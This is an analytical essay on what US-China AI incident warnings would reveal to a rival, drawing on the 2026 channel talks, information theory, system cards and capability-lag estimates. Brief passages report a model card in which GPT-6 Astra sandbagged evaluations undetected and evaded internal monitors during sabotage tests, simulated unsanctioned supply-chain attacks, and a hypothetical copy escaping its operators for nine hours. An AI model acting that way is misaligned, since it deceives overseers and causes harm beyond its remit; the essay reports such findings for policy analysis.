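# How much interstate AI warnings tell rivals that they do not already know

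## Interstate AI warnings and the claim that they reveal little

An interstate AI warning is an official message in which one government tells another about a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) capability or incident on its own side. The practice is new. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for messages about AI incidents, but neither has published rules for it.

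Suppose the US government told the Chinese government that an American laboratory had built a system able to carry out serious cyberattacks unaided. The warning would alert China to a danger. It might also reveal how far ahead the US was, which a government that sees AI as a race would rather keep secret. How much China would learn depends on what its analysts already knew from released models, published test scores, research papers, staff who changed employers and espionage. The important quantity is therefore the warning's *added information*, which is how much it changes the recipient's beliefs given what the recipient already knew. This could be large, close to nothing, or large on one point and nothing on the rest.

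### Incidents and capability crossings

A government could report either an incident or a capability crossing. An incident is harm or a loss of control over a system that has already happened, such as an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) breaking into a foreign hospital's network. A capability crossing occurs when a model's developer or a government testing body finds that the model can do something they had defined in advance as dangerous. This can happen before anything has gone wrong, and the model may still be on the company's own servers, unknown to anyone outside.

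The recipient of a warning may already know about an incident that reaches its territory, because the incident leaves traces there in server logs and broken services. But it lacks the explanation. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted by AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche considered AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and found it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A warning about such an incident would mostly supply a cause and a statement of intent. A capability crossing, by contrast, has no victim and leaves no logs, so a warning about one supplies the fact itself, which concerns the sender's own strength.

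Incident warnings and capability warnings overlap. A government that reports a runaway agent also admits that someone on its side has built an agent able to run away, and the details of what the agent got past are evidence of its skill. A laboratory accident that no outsider has noticed is the hardest case to classify. It is formally an incident, but a warning about it would give the recipient much the same information as a capability warning.

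A few terms help in judging what a rival can already see. The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not. *Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. A warning does not transfer the weights, so the recipient gets a statement about the model but no means of using it. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, so a rival can test it without a warning. A *system card* is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and foreign analysts can read any that are published. An *unreleased capability* is one that the developer has tested or uses internally but has neither made available nor described in public, so a rival cannot learn of it from published weights or system cards.

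### The US-China channel

The United States and China have held few official talks on AI. Their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, mainly to discuss military applications. Brookings, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, called the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. No further official dialogue on AI took place for more than two years, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found remarkable given the pace of the technology and the growing number of incidents. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to resume talks during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

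On 20 September 2026, at talks in Manhattan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials led by Vice Premier He Lifeng that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that he presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. The American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although that was the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Bessent told reporters afterwards that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. He was defending the channel as a source of information, and if he is right, a government that receives a warning should learn something it did not already know.

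China accepted within the week. The White House announced the outcome in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, and the Chinese State Council published its own version the next day. The relevant passages of both, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. Each government announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for what the American version calls "SI incidents" and the Chinese version "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, so the American wording does not limit the channel to future systems. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which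 CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) lists separately from the AI channel.

On 28 September, China's Ministry of Commerce said that Bessent and He would lead the dialogue and that the two teams had already held a first session during the September talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men are their countries' lead trade negotiators, which gives the dialogue senior sponsors but does not settle who would read an alert about a misbehaving model that arrived overnight.

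Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he spoke of a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. He also said that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

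Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The results on AI were broad and mostly oral. Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody explained what these would contain or when negotiators would write them. Bessent announced a shared understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that neither government put this into a written statement after the talks.

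It is unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have replaced a separate session. Neither KJZZ nor AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on Bessent's account of the summit, mentions such a session or any use of the incident channel. This is weak evidence that the channel has not been used, since a government that had sent or received a warning would have good reasons not to disclose it. But it does mean that there is no public example of a warning through this channel from which to judge what a recipient learns.

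### What the two governments have left open

The day after the White House announcement, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, on the eve of the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that there was still no public threshold, no named staff and no agreed step after an alert.

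Outside experts disagree about what would trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, set a higher threshold of grave damage to people or the economy, for instance when an AI system accidentally launches a cyberattack that knocks out a hospital. Stephen Wu, who founded the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked in comments to AFP whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. On Triolo's threshold, the channel could carry fairly regular traffic, some of it about events that did no damage, and the recipient would learn a little more about the sender's agents from each message. On Chan's, the channel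 might go unused for a long time, and any warning would come after serious damage had already occurred.

Triolo pointed out that before the two governments could exchange warnings, both would need domestic rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other country. He expected the work to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps within existing AI safety bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, added that news of an incident touching nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly, which suggests more than one route for warnings, depending on their gravity.

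LaRoche complained that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond after an alert, so one of them could mistake a technical fault for an attack. How much a warning adds depends partly on how well the recipient understands what it means. A bare message that "an incident has occurred" could give the recipient less information than its own network engineers could.

All of this concerns incidents. Neither government's announcement mentions a model crossing a dangerous capability threshold, and Bessent's November description, as EconoTimes paraphrased it, covers a serious incident involving the sender's own models. Sisson came closer to including such crossings when she distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, since the first category could include events that never leave a laboratory. The planned exchange on testing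 also comes close, although a laboratory can explain how it tests a model without disclosing the results. According to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent has suggested that later talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, but the spread of capabilities concerns who else might obtain them. Under the published wording, neither government has promised to tell the other if one of its laboratories crosses a dangerous threshold without an incident, though it could still choose to.

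### The racing objection and the reply

The main objection to such warnings is that the recipient learns from them how far ahead the sender is, then speeds up its own programme to close the gap, perhaps by cutting short the safety testing that the warning was supposed to encourage. A sender that expects this reaction has a reason to say nothing, so warnings stop just when they would be most useful.

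The objection has some force in the US-China case, because the two governments are openly competing. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that one reason talks on cooperation are difficult is that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in that position is also the most likely to respond to news of a rival's lead, since a country with no hope of catching up would gain less from racing to do so. McGuire nevertheless thought that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence between them.

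Others assume that a message can still tell a rival something new, and have looked for ways to limit what it gives away. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chan, as EconoTimes reported, thought cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details.

The reply to the objection disputes that assumption. If the recipient's analysts had already placed the sender at roughly the level that the warning describes, the warning does not change their estimate of the gap, and any sprint that follows probably had some other cause. Someone who makes this reply can accept that the two countries are racing and that news of a breakthrough would make them race harder. The claim is only that the warning is not where the rival gets the news. (Whether a warning that reveals little could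 still quicken a race is a further question, on which formal models of racing bear.)

The claim that warnings reveal little cannot be pushed too far, because a warning that changed none of the recipient's beliefs would be harmless but could hardly help it prepare for anything. Defenders of warnings need the narrower claim that a warning can reveal a good deal about a danger, or about the sender's intentions, but little new about the sender's lead. That may be easier to achieve for an incident, where the explanation is the valuable part, than for the crossing of a capability threshold, where the new capability can be both the danger and the sender's lead.

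There are three competing views of how much a warning tells a rival. The first is that rivals already know most of what it would contain from spying, model releases, test scores, papers and the movement of staff. The second is that the most important facts, especially about unreleased capabilities, stay inside the laboratories, so a warning about them could tell a rival a lot. The third is that official confirmation matters even when the recipient already knows the fact, because each government then knows that the other knows it too and can act on that.

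## How to measure what a warning adds

Information theory gives a way to calculate how much a warning tells a rival. The calculation uses three variables: $F$, the fact that the warning concerns (here, whether a capability crossing has happened); $K$, everything the recipient already has from other sources; and $W$, what the sender transmits, which may be nothing. The added information is how much the recipient's probability for the crossing changes when it is based on $K$ and $W$ together instead of $K$ alone.

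### Surprisal, entropy and mutual information

Surprisal measures how surprising it is to learn that something with probability $p$ has happened:

$$\text{surprisal} = \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

Information is measured in bits. News that a fair coin landed heads carries one bit, news of something already certain carries none, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. The measure uses a logarithm of the probability so that the information from independent events can be summed. For example, two heads in a row have a probability of one quarter and carry two bits, one for each toss.

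Before any news arrives, the recipient does not know which outcome it will hear about. Entropy is the surprisal it should expect on average, and so measures its uncertainty:

$$H(F) = \sum_f p(f)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(f)}$$

For a yes-or-no fact, entropy is zero when the recipient is sure of the answer and reaches its maximum of one bit when the recipient thinks both answers are equally likely. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) proved that any measure of uncertainty meeting three modest conditions must have the same form as entropy, up to the choice of unit. He also defined conditional entropy, written here as $H(F \mid K)$, as the average uncertainty about $F$ that remains once someone knows $K$.

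Conditional mutual information then gives the average added information:

$$I(F;W \mid K) = H(F \mid K) - H(F \mid K, W)$$

In words, this is the recipient's uncertainty with its other sources alone, minus its uncertainty once it also has whatever the sender transmits. It is zero when $W$ is no guide to $F$ beyond what $K$ already provides. For one particular message $w$, received by a government that already holds particular evidence $k$, the gain is

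$$D = \sum_f p(f \mid k,w)\,\log_2 \frac{p(f \mid k,w)}{p(f \mid k)}$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) introduces as a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Averaging it over all the messages the sender might send gives the mutual information. If a message makes the recipient certain that a crossing happened, $D$ is the surprisal of the crossing.

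People who think rivals already know a warning's contents believe that $H(F \mid K)$ is small, while those who think the important facts stay inside the laboratories believe that it is large, at least for unreleased capabilities. A low value of $I(F;W \mid K)$ is not evidence against the view that official confirmation matters, because that view concerns what each government knows about the other's knowledge.

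### One warning, two recipients

Suppose that one government is already 90% sure that a rival's laboratory has built a model able to carry out serious cyberattacks unaided, while another government puts the chance at 20%. (These figures are invented.) Both receive the same truthful warning and believe it completely. The first government gains $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or 0.15 bits, while the second gains $\log_2(1/0.2)$, or 2.3 bits, about fifteen times as much. The information a warning conveys therefore depends on what the recipient already believes, and a sender has to estimate those beliefs to know how much it would reveal.

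The difference between the two recipients shrinks if the sender offers a fully reliable report that answers yes or no every time. Such a report would remove an average of 0.47 bits of uncertainty for the confident recipient and 0.72 for the doubtful one. The confident recipient's average is higher than the 0.15 bits it would get from a "yes" because there is a one-in-ten chance of a "no", which would give it 3.3 bits. A well-informed rival may therefore learn more from having the channel than from any warning it expects to receive.

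Both calculations assume that the recipient fully believes the warning. If the doubtful recipient suspected that the warning was false or self-serving, and raised its estimate from 20% to only 80%, it would gain 1.2 bits instead of 2.3.

A warning can also be surprising for reasons that have little to do with the crossing. Suppose the confident recipient had expected the sender to report only one crossing in ten. It would have put the chance of receiving a warning at 9%, so receiving one carries 3.5 bits of surprise. Of those, 0.15 bits concern the crossing and 3.3 concern the sender's willingness to report it. A government that had expected to hear nothing may find the sender's willingness more interesting.

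### What a recipient learns from silence

An incident channel is unlikely to carry regular denials. The recipient hears a warning or hears nothing, and hearing nothing is also evidence if the recipient has some idea how often the sender would have reported. Let $p$ be the recipient's belief in a crossing and $r$ the share of crossings that the sender reports, and suppose that the sender never raises a false alarm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

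$$P(\text{crossing} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}$$

With $r$ at 90%, silence lowers the confident recipient's belief from 90% to 47% and the doubtful recipient's from 20% to 2%.

| | Recipient 90% sure | Recipient 20% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a truthful warning | 0.15 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Average gain from a fully reliable yes-or-no report | 0.47 bits | 0.72 bits |
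| Belief after silence, if the sender reports 90% of crossings | 47% | 2% |
| Gain from that silence | 0.82 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Average gain from the channel, if the sender reports 90% of crossings | 0.28 bits | 0.59 bits |

The confident recipient learns over five times as much from silence as from a warning. Silence also leaves it more uncertain than it began, since 47% is close to an even chance. The gain measures how far a belief moves, even if it moves away from certainty. Shannon's result that extra knowledge never increases uncertainty holds on average over all possible messages, but can fail for a single one.

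If warnings would raise a recipient's belief, their absence has to lower it, and a sender cannot avoid this by design. This follows from a general rule, used in *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2010), that a prior probability equals the average of the probabilities that could replace it, weighted by their likelihood. The confident recipient starts at 90% and has an 81% chance of rising to certainty and a 19% chance of falling to 47%, which average to 90%.

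The rule describes the recipient's own expectations, and a sender who starts with a different view can expect the recipient's belief to move in a particular direction. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, proved that, under certain conditions on how the evidence relates to the facts, a person expects better evidence to bring someone else's estimate closer to her own. An American official who thought that Chinese analysts were overestimating the US lead should therefore expect an honest channel to reduce their estimate. People who raise the racing objection usually assume the opposite case.

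These results depend on $r$, which the recipient has to guess. If the recipient thinks the sender reports only one crossing in ten, silence lowers a belief of 90% to just 89%. If it thinks the sender reports none, silence does not change its belief. Silence may also change what a recipient thinks of the sender. Suppose the confident recipient considers it equally likely that the sender is candid, reporting 90% of crossings, or secretive, reporting none. After silence, it should raise the chance that the sender is secretive from 50% to 84% and lower the chance of a crossing from 90% to 83%. For the doubtful recipient, the chance of a secretive sender rises only to 55%. A government that is nearly sure of a crossing and already doubts the sender will therefore reasonably read silence mostly as concealment.

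Silence could even make a recipient think a crossing is more likely, but only if the sender were more likely to be silent after a crossing than when nothing had happened. This could happen if the sender had been sending routine all-clear messages and then stopped.

A government may also stay silent without hiding anything, because the laboratory has not told it about the capability crossing. The domestic reporting rules that Triolo regarded as a precondition for the US-China channel would make this less likely, so silence would be more informative. Since neither government has promised to report crossings, a year without warnings on the channel would be weak evidence that none had happened.

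### What the recipient would do differently

Bits do not measure importance. Shannon set the meaning of messages aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem of transmitting them, and a bit about a coin toss counts the same as a bit about a weapon. To find out what a warning is worth to the recipient, one has to ask what the recipient would do with it. Liang defines the value of a source, for a given decision, as the best payoff the decision maker can expect with the source minus the best it can expect without it:

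$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,F) \mid W]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,F)]$$

Here $a$ is an action, $u$ is its payoff given the facts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is a probability-weighted average, always based on what the recipient already knows.

Suppose each recipient will start an emergency programme once its belief in a crossing passes 70%. This rule makes sense if acting on a real crossing brings a benefit of 3 units, acting on an imaginary one brings a loss of 7, and doing nothing brings neither. The confident recipient is already acting, so the warning does not change its behaviour. The warning raises the doubtful recipient's belief from 20% to certainty, which leads it to start a programme.

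If the sender reports 90% of crossings, access to the channel as a whole is worth 0.43 units to the confident recipient and 0.54 to the doubtful one, which is not a large gap. The doubtful recipient gets all of this value from warnings. The confident recipient gets it all from silence, which lowers its belief in a crossing to 47% and leads it to stand down from a programme that probably had no justification. It stands down only if silence brings its belief below 70%, and for that it must think that the sender reports at least about 74% of crossings. An honest channel could therefore sometimes slow down a well-informed rival, but only if the rival had good reason to think the channel honest.

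Extra information can fail to improve decisions even when every source is honest. In an exercise by Liang, a question has two equally likely answers, and a decision maker hears from a source that is right three times in four, then from a second, independent source of the same quality. The second source raises the information from 0.19 bits to 0.33, but the decision maker still chooses correctly 75% of the time. When the sources agree, the decision maker makes the same choice as with the first source alone, and when they disagree, either choice has an even chance of being right. An intelligence service could similarly collect a good deal of extra evidence without improving any of its decisions.

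The sharp 70% threshold is a simplification, because governments can add money, chips and staff in small amounts. A government that scales its effort to its belief will respond somewhat to a warning that moves it from 90% to certainty, and far more to one that moves it from 20% to certainty.

### When one source makes another redundant

To measure what an official warning about a laboratory adds for a rival that already has a good spy there, we need to compare the two sources. The statistician David Blackwell developed the standard way to do this in the early 1950s. One source is a *garbling* of another if someone who had only the second could reproduce the first's output by discarding detail or adding random noise. Blackwell's theorem says that one source is more valuable than another in every decision problem exactly when the other is a garbling of it (Wang 2026, *Complementary Information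 Sources*). In most pairs, neither source is a garbling of the other, so each is better for some decisions.

A garbled source can still add information for someone who already has the better one, as Liang shows with an example that fits the present case. Suppose the recipient's uncertainty about the size of the sender's lead has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. A stolen test report, with errors of variance 1, cuts that to 0.5. An official warning then arrives with a rougher estimate, whose errors have variance 2. If the sender's officials produced the warning by blurring the same report, the variance stays at 0.5 and the warning is redundant. If the warning rests on a separate evaluation with independent errors, the variance falls to 0.4. The warning is the poorer source in Blackwell's ranking in both cases.

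A warning $W$ is redundant when it depends on the fact $F$ only through what the recipient already has, $K$. In that case, $I(F;W \mid K)$ is zero. Börgers and colleagues give the example of two advisers who work from the same sources and say exactly the same thing, so anyone who has heard one learns nothing from the other. A rival with excellent spies could still learn from a warning based on evidence different from its own.

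Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, worked out when one source is more valuable than another regardless of the decision maker's goals and other sources. Every output of the better source must either settle the fact or determine the other source's output. A spy's reports would outrank an official warning in this sense only if each report either established whether a crossing had happened or let the recipient predict the warning. Few real intelligence sources could be that good. Blackwell's ranking also assumes a single decision maker. Sato and Shimizu (2025), in *Value of Information in Social Learning*, found that the ranking is not strict enough when people decide in turn and learn from each other's actions, as allied governments watching one another might.

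Sources can also make each other more valuable. Börgers and colleagues use the example of an enemy's encrypted messages and the key to them, each worthless alone. A warning could work like a key if it identified which of several intercepted project names belonged to the dangerous model. Börgers and colleagues also give a finance example, in which one analyst learns whether a company's lead engineer is leaving to found a competitor and another learns whether her technology is likely to succeed. Her departure is bad news for the company if the technology is promising and good news otherwise. Similarly, a rival that had watched researchers leave an AI laboratory might have to reinterpret those departures after a warning that the laboratory's project had worked. In such cases, a warning would add more for a recipient with good sources than for one with none.

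### The parts of a fact

So far the fact has been treated as a single yes or no. A real warning could cover at least six things that a recipient might know separately: that a model crossed a threshold, in what field (such as cyberattacks or biological weapons), how far past the threshold it has gone, when it crossed, by what method, and whether the system is under control. A report of the crossing alone gives only a minimum for the model's level. The date matters because a laboratory that crossed a threshold eight months ago has probably advanced further since then than one that crossed it last week. The method includes the training techniques, data and computing power that a rival would need to copy the result.

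Shannon's formula for joint uncertainty makes it possible to count these parts one at a time:

$$H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y \mid X)$$

The uncertainty about two things together is the uncertainty about the first plus the uncertainty about the second that remains once the first is known. Suppose the confident recipient, 90% sure of a crossing, thinks it equally likely to be in any of four fields. A warning of a crossing in biological weapons gives it 0.15 bits about whether there was a crossing and 2 bits about the field. Most of what it learns is therefore about the field. If the recipient had already been 90% sure that any crossing would be in that field, the warning would give it only 0.3 bits in total.

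The recipient's other sources may also each cover a different part. Wang describes a case with three possible states, in which one source reveals only whether the first state holds and another only whether the third does. The states could be a crossing in cyberattacks, no crossing, and a crossing in biological weapons. A ministry that protects hospital networks would want the source on cyberattacks, and one that screens orders for synthetic DNA would want the source on biological weapons. Neither source makes the other redundant, and if asked only whether the rival "already knows", the two ministries would give different answers.

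Dividing the fact this way also makes precise the defenders' narrower claim that a warning can reveal more about the danger than about the sender's lead. Level, date and method bear mainly on the lead, while field and control bear mainly on the danger, so the claim is that $I(\text{control};W \mid K)$ can be large while $I(\text{level};W \mid K)$ stays small. For example, a rival that had thoroughly tested a released model might have a good idea of its level but not know that a copy inside the laboratory had evaded its operators for nine hours. Most of the information in a warning about the escape would be new to that rival and would concern control.

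However, the parts are seldom independent. If the recipient had not tested the model, the same nine hours would be evidence of considerable skill, and the recipient would raise its estimate of the level even though the warning did not mention it. Careful wording can therefore hide only so much, because a recipient can sometimes infer an omitted part from the others.

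## The view that rivals already know: releases, tests, papers and access to models

A foreign government can learn a lot about American AI models without stealing anything. American companies sell access to most of their models, publish long reports on their tests, and give models to outside groups for scoring. Of the six parts of a capability crossing, these open sources cover the field well, level and control fairly well, and method poorly.

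### Using the models

The most direct way to find out what a model can do is to use it. An outsider with access can set any task, repeat it thousands of times and compare the answers with those of its own models. The results establish a minimum for the model's ability in each field tested. They also show that the developer had reached that level by the model's release date. But using a model reveals little about how the developer trained it, and nothing about whether an earlier copy misbehaved inside the laboratory.

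The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reported that the model trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Both governments could learn this without a message from Beijing.

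Chinese analysts face a bigger obstacle, because the leading American models run on their developers' own servers and the developers restrict access from China. The best public evidence that Chinese companies get past it is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory published on 8 September 2026 by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The purpose was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. China rejected the accusation as "groundless", according to The Straits Times'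 *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

If the agencies are right, engineers at six Chinese companies know the American models very well. To choose what to copy, they would have had to find out where those models were better than their own, in areas such as programming, mathematics and legal work. They would also have learned this quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reported that by the middle of the year Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from it and from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agencies also said that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software. These engineers would have learned nothing from a warning that American models had become very good at programming.

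The advisory calls for caution because it comes from one side of the rivalry and at least one passage cannot be right as written. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released it at the end of September 2025. This casts doubt on the details more than on the general claim.

Even if every detail in the advisory were correct, it would be stronger evidence that the companies know the models' commercial capabilities than that they know the dangerous ones. A company that collects a model's answers about programming and customer service has not tested whether the model can break into a hospital network, and the developer's safeguards are meant to block such requests. A warning would go to the Chinese government, which may never learn some of what the companies know. The government's "awareness" of the copying does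 not mean that officials have seen the results.

### System cards and outside tests

A rival that cannot test a model for a dangerous capability can often read about it in the developer's system card. These cards make models easier to compare when several developers use the same test. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI included ARC-AGI results in their public model cards in 2025.

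System cards can also disclose problems with controlling a model. OpenAI released its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without detection, and when they told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. The card gave foreign governments information they might otherwise have expected to get only from a confidential warning.

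Outside testers add to the system cards. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach a target through software it depends on. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* noted that OpenAI omitted independent findings of this kind from its launch announcement but described them in the system card. A foreign analyst who read the whole card would have learned the gist of these findings on the day of release.

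Other groups score many models on the same scale. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The research organisation METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Tracked over time, these scores show how fast models are improving as well as how capable they are now. An analyst who extends the trend can reasonably guess what the next American model will do before anyone announces it, and a warning that matches the guess adds little.

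### Papers, and whether laboratories publish less than before

System cards are much less informative about method. Astra's card has only a few general paragraphs on data and training. OpenAI says it used diverse datasets and trained the model to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The same is true of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. The section does not give the model's size or the computing power used, or describe any new technique.

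Research papers leave things out too. In a technical report on its V3 model, DeepSeek put the training cost at $5.6 million. The US agencies called this figure misleading because it excludes the true cost of the data that they say DeepSeek got by distillation. A reader of the report would have learned something about how DeepSeek built the model but might have underestimated what it would cost a rival to repeat it.

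Epoch AI's table of models offers some evidence on whether laboratories now publish less. Epoch estimates the computing power used to train each model and grades its confidence in the figure. The grade is "confident" for OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, "likely" for GPT-4, from 2023, and "speculative" for GPT-5, from 2025. The table has no estimate for GPT-5.5, but it has one for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which came out a day later with open weights. These are one group's estimates for one company's models, and a blank may only mean that nobody has done the work. Still, they are consistent with the thin training section in Astra's card. OpenAI appears to have become more secretive about how it builds models while publishing a great deal about what they can do.

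If other American laboratories have done the same, a rival would learn a lot from a warning that described the method, but might learn little from one that gave only the field and level. A sender has no obvious reason to include the method, since the recipient does not need it to prepare for a cyberattack.

### How far behind the followers are

The models that rivals build are a second kind of evidence. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months behind on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. They then averaged the time between the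 two dates.

The result depends on how strictly one defines catching up. Edwards and Emberson counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations with resampled test scores. When they required its estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

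The British government has its own measurements for cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treated the second comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations.

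A short lag suggests good knowledge of the frontier. Engineers who have built a model as capable as American models from four months earlier know from experience what such a model can do and roughly what it takes to make one. If a US warning in June had concerned an ability that Opus 4.6 already had in February, Chinese engineers could have studied a similar ability in their own model.

But a laboratory can catch up without knowing much about the leader. It might find its own route to the same results, or use distillation to copy a model's answers without learning how the developer built the original. A country could also know exactly how a rival built a model and still trail because it lacks chips. The lag is therefore an indirect measure of knowledge, and estimates based on it could be too high or too low.

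The estimate also measures the gap from one release to another. Edwards and Emberson warned that they may have understated the gap, partly because leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models. The average is also a poor guide to sudden jumps. Two American models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would match them. Warnings about capability crossings would often concern jumps of this kind.

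### What a warning about GPT-6 Astra could have added

With OpenAI's disclosures about Astra, the argument can be checked against a real case of a model crossing a capability threshold. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a model can reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

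On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from tests over the previous few days that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release. An American official who wanted to warn Beijing before the public knew would have had a few days at most, and probably only hours.

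After 7 August, a US warning could mainly have added how likely it was that Astra had crossed the threshold. "Cannot rule out" might mean a chance of one in ten or nine in ten. If Chinese analysts had taken it to mean an even chance, an official statement that Astra had crossed the threshold would have given them one bit of information, provided they fully believed it. However, OpenAI was still testing the model and had yet to work with government agencies on the question, so the US government may have had nothing firmer to tell China than OpenAI had already said publicly.

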